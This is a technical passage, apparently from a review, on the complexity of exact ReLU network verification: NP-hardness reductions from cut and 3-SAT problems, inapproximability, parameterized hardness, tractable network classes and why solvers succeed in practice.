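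Without transfer, the user has to collect training data for each new network. On the Marabou benchmark, running α,β-CROWN on 400 training queries takes about 41 GPU hours. The model then saves about 10 hours on the next 100 queries. The training runs also provide answers, but the method is worthwhile only when many queries on the same network follow.

Predictions can also become outdated when a solver changes. For example, α,β-CROWN left far fewer of the competition's CIFAR-100 queries unsolved in 2026 than in 2025. A model trained on runs of the older version could stop runs that the newer one would finish. Rankings of verifiers also become outdated, and the comparison by König and colleagues covers versions from around 2022.

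Timeout prediction could make portfolios more efficient by stopping the solvers least likely to finish and giving their time to the others. König considered this but found that the verifiers in the timeout study didn't complement each other enough on its benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved the most queries on all eleven benchmarks. König suggests this is because each verifier used settings tailored to the benchmark.

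Portfolios can also combine different settings of one solver. For a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, König ran several complementary configurations in parallel and stopped them all when one finished. This substantially reduced run times and solved more queries, even after counting the extra computation.

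## What the NP-hardness proofs show

The NP-hardness of verification limits every solver and every portfolio of solvers, including any that nobody has written yet.

### Certificates and reductions

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how computing time grows with the length of the input. For verification, that length is the number of digits needed to write down the network, the region and the property. The class P contains the problems solvable in polynomial time, meaning time below a fixed power of the length. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, even if finding the certificate takes far longer. A problem is in coNP if every no answer has such a certificate.

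A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B would therefore give a fast algorithm for A. B is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. One reduction from a known NP-complete problem is enough to prove that B is NP-hard.

### Unsafe queries have short proofs

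The natural certificate for an unsafe query is a counterexample, because anyone can run the network on it. Katz et al. (2017), who introduced Reluplex, argued this way. But inputs are real numbers, so the argument also needs a proof that some counterexample has few enough digits. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, point out that this step was missing and use a different certificate, one bit per ReLU that gives its phase. Given these phases, we can check in polynomial time, by solving a linear program, whether any input in the region produces them and violates the property. A counterexample exists exactly when some choice of phases passes this check.

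This is the linear program that branch and bound solves at a leaf. The certificate identifies the right leaf, so checking it needs no search. The expanded article, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also fills the original gap. It shows that every unsafe query has a short counterexample, because if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with only polynomially many digits.

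Deciding whether a query is unsafe is therefore in NP, and deciding whether it is safe is in coNP. A completed search tree proves safety, but it can have exponentially many leaves. Because verification is also NP-hard, NP would equal coNP if every safe query had a short proof that could be checked quickly. Most complexity theorists doubt that the two classes are equal.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, describes the phase argument as the simplest case of a theorem that Sontag proved in 1985 about formulas with real variables, addition and comparison. The argument works because the weights are constants. If a query also covers errors in the stored weights, its constraints multiply unknown weights by unknown values, and a linear program can't express them. Wurm proves that verification is then as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations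 and inequalities has a real solution, even for networks without ReLUs.

### A reduction from cuts in a graph

A graph consists of vertices, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. When the vertices are divided into two groups, the edges between the groups form a cut. Deciding whether a graph has a cut with at least k edges is NP-complete.

To turn this into a verification query, give the network one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each vertex and two neurons for each edge. Let

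g(x) = Σ [ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all edges {i, j}. One of an edge's two neurons outputs the difference between its inputs and the other outputs zero, so the edge contributes |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

The maximum of g over the box is the size of the largest cut. Soltanalian (2026) proves this in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. If all inputs except one stay fixed, g is a convex function of the remaining input, so that input can be moved to 0 or 1 without lowering g. Doing this for each input in turn leads to a corner of the box. At a corner, each edge contributes 1 to g if its ends have different values and 0 otherwise, so g counts the edges between the vertices at 0 and those at 1.

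The query is whether k − 1/2 − g(x) is positive throughout the box. If the graph has a cut with at least k edges, the smallest output is at most −1/2. Otherwise it is at least 1/2, because the size of a cut is a whole number. The query is unsafe exactly when such a cut exists, so a polynomial-time verifier would solve the cut problem in polynomial time.

In a triangle, at least two of the three vertices are always in the same group, so the largest cut has two of the three edges. The network for the triangle has six neurons, two for each edge, and each has a pre-activation between −1 and 1. All six are unstable, which gives 64 nominal patterns. Except when two inputs are equal, the two neurons for an edge have opposite phases, so at most eight patterns can occur on a region with nonzero volume. Two of the eight are impossible because they would require x₁ > x₂ > x₃ > x₁ or the reverse. The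 other six correspond to the six possible orders of the inputs.

The triangle relaxation gives the outputs of an edge's two neurons upper bounds of (xᵢ − xⱼ + 1)/2 and (xⱼ − xᵢ + 1)/2. These bounds add up to 1 for any inputs, so all three edges can count as cut at once, and the relaxed network's maximum is 3. A solver that relies on this relaxation has to branch to prove that g never exceeds 2.

One split leaves the bound at 3. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the edge between them contributes exactly x₁ − x₂, which can still be 1, and the other two edges can each contribute 1 in the relaxation. The bound falls to 2 only when the splits determine the whole order. With x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ x₃, for example, g equals 2(x₁ − x₃). A solver that splits only on phases therefore needs six leaves, one for each order.

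### From many outputs to one

Katz and colleagues used a reduction from 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying clauses of three possibly negated variables. Inputs of 1 and 0 stand for true and false, and a negated variable has the value 1 − x. A clause whose three terms have values v₁, v₂ and v₃ becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − v₁ − v₂ − v₃),

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if all are false. With m clauses, the sum is m exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them.

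But the inputs can also lie between 0 and 1. Setting them all to 1/2 gives every clause a total of 3/2, so any formula would appear satisfiable. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues added one output per variable, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), where ε is a small constant here, and required it to be at most ε. Sälzer and Lange show that every x between 0 and 1 meets this requirement, so the original proof does not establish NP-hardness. The problem is still NP-hard, and they repair the proof by replacing the extra output with |x − 1/2| − 1/2, written with two ReLUs, which is zero only at 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues later repaired their proof in a different way.

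Sälzer and Lange then reduce the network to a single hidden layer and a single output. For n variables, the output is

y = Σ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σ ReLU(1 − v₁ − v₂ − v₃),

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. The first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only when every input is 0 or 1. Each violated clause then subtracts 1. If the formula is satisfiable, the maximum of y is therefore n/2. If it isn't, y is at most n/2 − 1, provided that each clause contains three different variables. Moving inputs away from 0 and 1 can reduce the penalty for a violated clause, but it lowers the first sum by at least as much as it saves on that clause.

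Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, remove the dependence on the unit box. They give the edges whole-number weights, which may be negative, and use the network

f(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|.

Deciding whether a graph has a cut with positive total weight is NP-complete. When the inputs to f are sorted in increasing order, each gap between neighbouring values gives a cut that separates the vertices below the gap from those above it. The value of f is the sum of the gaps, each multiplied by the weight of its cut, so f can be positive only if some cut has positive weight.

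Multiplying all inputs by a positive number multiplies f by the same number, so if f is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Suitable biases can move the origin to the centre of any region. Verification therefore remains NP-hard for every fixed region that contains a ball, however small. Choosing a smaller ε does not remove the worst case, because every neuron in these networks switches between active and inactive at the centre and so stays unstable at any positive radius.

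The table compares the restrictions under which the problem remains NP-hard.

| Result | Hidden layers | Outputs | Input region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues, 2017 (as repaired) | one, after merging linear nodes | one more than the inputs | unit box |
| Sälzer and Lange, simple structure | one | one | unit box |
| Sälzer and Lange, three weight values | eight layers in all | one more than the inputs | all inputs |
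| Froese and colleagues | one | one | any fixed region containing a ball |

The three values allowed for weights and biases are zero, one positive number and one negative number. Froese and colleagues describe the case of one hidden layer and one output as previously open, but Sälzer and Lange had already settled it for the unit box, and Froese and colleagues extended the result to any region.

### Approximate answers

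Some NP-hard problems, such as maximum cut, are easy to approximate. Putting each vertex into one of two groups at random cuts half of a graph's m edges on average, so some cut contains at least m/2 edges. The triangle relaxation of the unweighted cut network always gives an upper bound of m, which is at most twice the true maximum. A query is therefore always safe if k is above m and always unsafe if k is at most m/2, so only queries with m/2 < k ≤ m can be hard.

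A query can be hard even when there is a substantial gap between the safe and unsafe cases. Soltanalian constructs another network with one hidden layer from a 3-SAT formula, using four ReLUs per clause. If the formula has m clauses, the network's maximum over the unit box is exactly (m − u)/3, where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment violates. It is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses, so it is also NP-hard to distinguish networks with a maximum of m/3 from those with a maximum of at most 0.3m.

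A threshold halfway between these values leaves a gap of m/60 on either side, and the gap grows with the network. So in the worst case a query can be hard without being close to the border between safe and unsafe, although queries near the critical radius may be the hardest in practice. Soltanalian uses the gap to show that small random changes to the weights don't remove the hardness.

When a network has both positive and negative weights, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate its maximum output within a fixed factor unless P = NP. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that an estimate within any multiplicative factor would reveal whether the maximum is positive, which is NP-hard to decide. The result depends on measuring error relative to zero. Adding a large constant to the output makes the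 relative error small, but verification remains just as hard once the threshold is shifted by the same amount.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that the critical radius is hard even to approximate when perturbations are measured in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all inputs. If an algorithm certifies a radius r and the true critical radius is r₀, its approximation ratio is r₀/r. Using a reduction from the set cover problem, they show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, unless P = NP. The o(1) term tends to zero as n grows, so the theorem rules out a guaranteed ratio of 0.99 ln n, for example. The theorem describes growth with n and doesn't set a limit for any particular network size.

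The weighted cut network can be used to prove that approximating the critical radius in the ℓ∞ norm within any finite factor is NP-hard. Suppose the output is c − f(x), with c > 0, and the original input is zero. If the heaviest cut has positive weight W, the critical radius is c/(2W). If no cut has positive weight, there is no counterexample at any radius. Any such approximation algorithm would have to distinguish these cases, and deciding whether a cut of positive weight exists is NP-hard.

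These limits apply to guarantees that must hold for every network, so bounds on particular networks can be much better. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' own fast methods certified radii within a factor of two to three of Reluplex's exact values and ran more than 10,000 times faster.

### What the theorems imply for actual queries

NP-hardness means that no algorithm can answer every verification query correctly in polynomial time unless P = NP, which was still an open question in early December 2026.

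The NP-hardness theorems concern infinite families of queries. A single query or a finite benchmark cannot be NP-hard, because a program that stores the answers solves it immediately. The theorems also don't imply any particular run time at a given size. At n = 1,000, an exponential-time algorithm that takes 2^(n/100) steps needs only 1,024, while a polynomial-time algorithm that takes n²⁰ steps needs 10⁶⁰.

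The exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, gives a lower bound on how fast the running time must grow. It states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^(o(n)), which implies that the time must also be exponential in the number of variables plus clauses. Sälzer and Lange's network with one output has 2n + m neurons, where m is the number of clauses, so under this hypothesis there is a constant c > 0 such that no solver can answer every query with U unstable neurons in time 2^(cU). This is weaker than the Ω(2^U) bound that some papers assert, because c could be very small. If c were 0.001, the bound would double only with every thousand additional unstable neurons.

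If P ≠ NP, NP-hardness implies that no algorithm can solve every verification query in polynomial time, but it doesn't identify particular queries that are hard for every solver. The exponential lower bound for the artificial family described earlier doesn't depend on that assumption, but it covers only one kind of solver.

None of these theorems shows that trained networks are hard to verify, because the reductions choose the weights to represent a graph or a formula, whereas training chooses them to fit data. Sälzer and Lange's results show that limiting depth, the number of outputs or the choice of weight values is not enough by itself to guarantee fast verification. They also argue that practical networks easily meet the structural conditions for NP-hardness, so useful classes of networks with polynomial-time verification are unlikely. But a class can contain hard queries even if nearly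 all its members are easy, and trained networks may share properties that these restrictions don't capture. Soltanalian states that the hardness theorem is not a claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

The theorems also don't show how common hard queries are. Even the cut networks include infinitely many easy cases. If a graph's vertices can be divided into two groups so that every edge runs between them, the largest cut contains all m edges. The triangle relaxation then gives the exact maximum, and no safe query needs a split, however many neurons are unstable.

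## Which restrictions make exact verification tractable, and whether they explain solver success

Exact verification is NP-hard, so no algorithm is fast on all queries unless P = NP, but many NP-hard problems become easy under an extra condition. If all the queries that solvers answer quickly met such a condition, it would explain the solvers' speed. To support this explanation, a theorem must guarantee fast verification under the condition, and measured queries must satisfy it well enough for the guaranteed running time to be practical.

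### Few unstable neurons

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in a quantity k if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·N^c, where N is the length of the input, f can be any function, and c doesn't depend on k. Verification is fixed-parameter tractable in U, the number of unstable neurons, because solving at most 2^U linear programs answers any query, and stable neurons make each program larger but don't add more programs.

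This guarantee is useful only for small U. At 1,000 linear programs per second, checking every combination takes about 17 minutes for 20 unstable neurons, 12 days for 30 and 35 years for 40. Among the eleven networks that Tjeng and colleagues verified, the lowest average was 55 unstable neurons per image. Trying every combination for 55 neurons would take more than a million years, but the solver needed an average of 87 nodes.

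Actual run times don't follow the 2^U ceiling either. In the digit experiments of Xiao and colleagues, removing small weights lowered the average number of unstable neurons by 2, and then removing rarely needed ReLUs lowered it by another 225. These steps lowered the ceiling by factors of 4 and about 5 × 10⁶⁷, respectively, but each cut the solve time by a little under half.

The guarantee doesn't extend to queries that cover errors in the stored weights, which Wurm proves can be hard even without ReLUs.

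### Few inputs

When a network has few inputs, a solver can list the regions on which the network is linear. Froese and colleagues' paper on parameterized hardness describes an algorithm that, like LayerCert, subdivides the input space one layer at a time. Their algorithm doesn't discard large regions early, so it has to solve linear programs in every piece of the final subdivision.

With d inputs and at most n neurons per layer, each hidden layer multiplies the number of pieces by at most about n^d. A network with ℓ layers, counting the output layer, has ℓ − 1 hidden layers, so the running time is about n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial. The table compares this figure and 2^U with measured searches.

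| Queries | 2^U | n^((ℓ−1)d) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer, SDP-trained | 10⁹⁰ | 10²¹¹⁶ | 4,641 nodes on average |
| Photographs, residual network | 10⁵⁷⁴ | more than 10¹¹⁰⁰⁰ | 41 nodes on average |
| ACAS Xu, six hidden layers of 50 neurons | at most 10⁹⁰ | 10⁵¹ | 0.01 to 77.5 seconds for safe queries (nnenum) |

For the image classifiers, the guarantee based on the number of inputs is far weaker than the one based on the number of unstable neurons. On ACAS Xu, having only five inputs lowers the worst case by a factor of about 10³⁹, to 10⁵¹ steps, which is still too many to run.

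### Whether a better algorithm for few inputs is possible

A fixed-parameter tractable algorithm would be much faster than enumeration because the exponent of N would not depend on d. With d = 5 and N = 1,000, for example, 2^d·N² is 32 million, while N^d is 10¹⁵. Froese and colleagues show that such an algorithm probably doesn't exist.

Their evidence is a form of hardness defined for problems with a parameter. Researchers believe that the classes W[1], W[2] and so on each contain problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. A standard problem in W[1] is deciding whether a graph contains a clique of size k, meaning k vertices that are all joined to one another. In a graph with n vertices, testing every group of k vertices takes about n^k steps. A problem is W[1]-hard if a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm for it would give one for every problem in W[1], including the clique problem.

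The reduction has to keep the number of inputs small, and the cut network from the previous section uses too many, one per vertex. Froese and colleagues instead give each vertex one of k colours and ask whether the graph has a clique with one vertex of each colour. Their network needs only one input per colour, and the value of that input selects a vertex. They number the vertices so that every pair has a different sum, which lets the network detect an edge from the sum of two inputs.

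Suppose the red vertices have numbers 1 and 2, the blue vertices have numbers 4 and 8, and the only edge joins vertices 2 and 4. The network takes an input x for red and an input y for blue, and adds narrow spikes of height 1 at x = 1 and x = 2, at y = 4 and y = 8, and at x + y = 6. Each spike takes three ReLUs. The output reaches 3 at (2, 4), where two vertex spikes and the edge spike coincide. Without that edge, the maximum would be 2. For k colours, the maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the clique exists and at least 1 lower if it doesn't.

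Finding a clique of size k therefore reduces to verifying a network with k inputs and one hidden layer. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the running-time exponent of any clique algorithm must grow at least in proportion to k. The exponent for verification must then grow in proportion to the number of inputs d, as it does in enumeration. Each additional layer raises the hardness by one level of the W hierarchy, so verifying ℓ-layer networks is W[ℓ − 1]-hard.

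Each hidden neuron in the one-hidden-layer construction has only a few non-zero weights, all of moderate size. Pruning made the SDP-trained digit classifier much faster to verify, but sparsity alone can't guarantee such a speedup.

Some questions about ReLU networks are easier than this in low dimension. In their earlier paper on injectivity, Froese and colleagues study whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. For input dimension d, their search tree has at most (d + 1)^d nodes, regardless of how many neurons the layer has. When d = 5, the limit is 7,776 nodes.

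Verification is NP-hard even for networks with one input if depth is unlimited. Froese and colleagues show this by packing k choices into the digits of a single number, which successive layers extract. Given 347, for example, the first layer counts how many of 100, 200, …, 900 are no larger than the input, which gives 3. The network then subtracts 300, and the next layer finds the 4 in the same way. A network can therefore use additional layers in place of many inputs.

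The exponential time hypothesis is unproved, and two other well-known hypotheses about running times failed in October 2026. The 3SUM hypothesis was that finding three of n numbers that add up to zero takes essentially n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths hypothesis was that computing the distances between all pairs of n points in a network takes essentially n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

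These algorithms don't invalidate the bounds for verification. No known argument derives either refuted hypothesis from the exponential time hypothesis, so refuting them doesn't give a faster algorithm for 3-SAT. The exponential time hypothesis also gives a weaker bound here, which rules out an exponent that grows more slowly than d but not one that is smaller than d by a constant factor. Froese and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm could run in time n^(cd) for some c below 1.

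### Shallow, lattice and convex networks

Some architectures can be verified in polynomial time if the number of inputs is fixed. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) gives algorithms for two of them. For a network with one hidden layer, the algorithm lists the regions formed by the neurons' hyperplanes and solves a linear program in each region for every output constraint.

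Their other architecture, the two-level lattice network, computes the largest of several minima of linear functions, such as max(min(f₁, f₂), min(f₂, f₃)). Its output can switch from one linear function to another only on the hyperplane where the two are equal. The algorithm cuts the input space along all such hyperplanes. Within each region the order of the functions is fixed, so the output is a single known linear function. Ten functions of two inputs give 45 lines and at most 1,036 regions.

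Both algorithms take exponential time in the number of inputs, so they don't help with images. Any ReLU network can be rewritten as a lattice, but the lattice needs parameters for every distinct linear function, so it may be exponentially larger than the original network. Ferlez and Shoukry note this for deep networks whose number of linear pieces grows exponentially with depth. Verification is polynomial only in the size of the lattice.

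Convexity can make verification easy even with many inputs. In an input-convex network, all weights after the first layer are non-negative, so the output is a convex function of the input. To minimise this output, a linear program needs only the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z for each ReLU, where z is the ReLU's input and y is its output. Raising y above max(0, z) cannot lower the network's output, so the relaxation is exact and the solver does not have to split any neurons.

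A solver can quickly prove that the output of an input-convex network stays above a threshold, but not in general that it stays below one. The cut network from the previous section is input-convex, and finding its maximum is NP-hard. Froese and colleagues mention input-convex networks as a possible way around their hardness results. Ordinary image classifiers don't have this structure, so it doesn't explain why solvers succeed on them.

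### Hardness that survives noise

Perhaps hard queries depend on exact coincidences that trained networks don't have. In the cut network, all neurons change phase at the centre of the region and all weights have the same size. Training is unlikely to produce such an arrangement.

Smoothed analysis can test this idea. An adversary chooses the worst possible instance, random noise slightly changes every number in it, and the running time is averaged over the noise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used it to explain the success of the simplex method, which solves a linear program by moving from corner to corner of the feasible region. The method can take exponentially many steps on specially built problems, but the average number of steps is polynomial after a little noise is added.

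Soltanalian proves that noise in the weights gives no such guarantee for exact verification. The proof uses the network with four ReLUs per clause mentioned in the previous section. If v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the values of a clause's three terms, the clause contributes

(2/3)·Σ ReLU(vⱼ − 1/2) − ReLU((v₁ + v₂ + v₃)/3 − 1/3).

When t terms are true and the rest are false, the first part is t/3. The second part subtracts (t − 1)/3 if t is at least 1, so every satisfied clause contributes 1/3 and every violated clause contributes 0. Rounding each input to 0 or 1 never lowers the total, so the maximum is (m − u)/3, as stated in the previous section, where m is the number of clauses and u is the number that the best assignment violates.

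For the formulas described there, which are hard to tell apart, this maximum is at least m/60 away from the threshold, so noise must move the output by at least that much to change the answer. Soltanalian adds an independent normal random value with standard deviation σ to every weight and bias, then clips and rounds the result. Changing a hidden weight or bias by δ moves the output by at most 2δ, and the other parameters have smaller effects. Changing every parameter by up to δ moves the output by at most 23mδ. At σ = 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, the average total effect of the noise is at most about 0.009m, while the margin is about 0.017m. Both grow in proportion to m, so the margin stays larger than the average effect as the network grows. The chance that the noise changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8).

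If a verifier had polynomial average running time on these noisy networks, a randomised algorithm could therefore decide the original formulas in polynomial time. It would build the network, add noise and run the verifier with a time limit, and its total chance of error would be below one third. BPP is the class of problems that randomised polynomial-time algorithms can solve with such an error rate. The verifier can therefore exist only if NP is contained in BPP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

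The argument works only if the margin grows. Soltanalian compared networks made of independent blocks, each with eight clauses, one of which is violated by every assignment. The proof's test for an unchanged answer succeeded half the time at a noise level of σ ≈ 0.00115 with one block and 0.00113 with 128. When only one of the 128 blocks contained an unavoidable violation, the margin stayed constant and the tolerable noise fell to 0.0000085.

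The theorem doesn't show that noisy trained networks are hard to verify. An adversary chooses the network before noise is added, and the noise doesn't change the input region or the threshold. Soltanalian's experiments check the algebra and the effect of noise on the answer, but don't time solvers on noisy versions of trained networks. So the absence of exact coincidences might still help in practice, but it can't support a general guarantee.

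### Margins larger than the relaxation error

The clause network also shows that a large margin is not enough by itself. For each neuron ReLU(vⱼ − 1/2), the triangle relaxation allows outputs up to vⱼ/2. With all inputs at 1/2, every clause can contribute 1/3, so the relaxed maximum is m/3 for every formula, satisfiable or not. If the best assignment violates a tenth of the clauses, the true maximum is 0.3m, and the relaxation error of m/30 is twice the margin of m/60.

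Splitting one variable at 1/2 doesn't lower this bound, because a clause with one false term can still contribute 1/3 if its other two inputs stay at 1/2. The bound can fall only after the splits make at least two terms false in the same clause.

When the error is smaller than the margin, the first relaxed bound proves the query safe in polynomial time, however many unstable neurons, inputs or layers the network has. The same reasoning covers queries that need a short search. Suppose fixing the phases of some s neurons makes the relaxed bound positive in all 2^s cases. A solver that tries every set of s neurons then solves at most C(U, s)·2^s linear programs. With U = 121, this is 29,040 for s = 2 but about 10¹⁷ for s = 10. The splitting rule matters because a solver that picks the right ten neurons from the start needs only 1,024 leaves.

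The table shows which conditions can account for the measurements described in earlier sections.

| Observation | Few unstable neurons | Few inputs | Margin compared with error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The residual network has 1,906 unstable neurons per image but needs 41 nodes on average | no | no | yes |
| ReluSplitter slows solvers without changing the function | yes | no | yes |
| On PCAMNIST, changing only the output constant changes run time, which is longest near zero margin | no | no | yes |
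| Two consistency-trained networks with similar shares of stable neurons have 0% and 38.9% of images proved safe | no | no | possibly, but the errors are unknown |
| Input splitting works on ACAS Xu but poorly on digit images | no | yes | only in part |

Comparing margin with error fits most of these observations because it combines several sources of difficulty, including the number of unstable neurons, the width of their ranges and the radius. The timeout predictions of Kaulen and colleagues are consistent with this, since for α,β-CROWN they relied more on the current lower bound than on the number of unstable neurons.

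*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* reports tests of the software verifier ESBMC on networks that approximate polynomials, with three safe and three unsafe properties per network. The benchmark's creators expected the properties closest to the threshold to be hardest, but they found no peak in difficulty there, and all the unsafe queries appeared easier. However, ESBMC solved only the six simplest queries, so a peak among the others would not have shown up.

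The explanation is also incomplete because it covers only safe queries. Success on an unsafe query depends on how easily an attack or the search finds a counterexample. Even for safe queries, the first bound doesn't determine how much each split will improve it, so if two queries start with the same shortfall, one may need two splits and the other fifty.

Another weakness is that the error is known only after the solver computes bounds, and the exact margin only after it solves the query. Saying that the error was smaller than the margin therefore comes close to restating that the solver succeeded without a search. For a real guarantee, we would need to predict this success from properties of the network that are easy to check.

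One such guarantee exists, but it is too weak for most networks. For each layer, let κ be the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron. If every input moves by at most ε, the output moves by at most ε times the product of the κ values, and interval arithmetic always gives a bound at least this tight. If the output at the centre of the region is larger than ε times that product, a single pass of interval arithmetic proves the query safe.

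Troxell and colleagues design their contractive networks to have small κ values. By contrast, for the random digit network modelled earlier, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the product of the κ values is about 22.3 × 11.3 × 11.3, or 2,850. A typical output is around 1, so the guarantee applies only up to a radius of about 0.00035, less than a tenth of one brightness step.

Tighter relaxations can't provide a guarantee for all networks either, because of the limits on joint relaxations described earlier. Mao and colleagues, who proved those limits, also show that every network can be rewritten, without changing its function on the region, so that the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation gives exact bounds. But their construction adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, which must be known in advance.

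Average-case results come closer to describing ordinary networks. Hanin and Rolnick's estimate gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ regions for a random network the size of ACAS Xu, far below the 10⁵¹ steps in the first table. But the number of regions is not the number of nodes that branch and bound visits, and the estimate still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

No theorem appears to guarantee that a solver will quickly verify networks produced by ordinary or certified training. Such a theorem would have to show that training leaves most inputs with a sufficient margin, and that a small number of splits reduces the error below that margin. Froese and colleagues write that it isn't clear which assumptions would be natural, or whether networks trained on real data satisfy them. Soltanalian leaves open the possibility of polynomial-time algorithms based on margins that training creates.

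For a particular network, measurement can provide a statistical guarantee instead. On the residual network, 0.31% of 10,000 test images reached the 20-minute limit. If those images are a random sample, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives 95% confidence that the timeout rate on further images from the same source is below 2%. The guarantee applies only to that network, radius, solver and machine.
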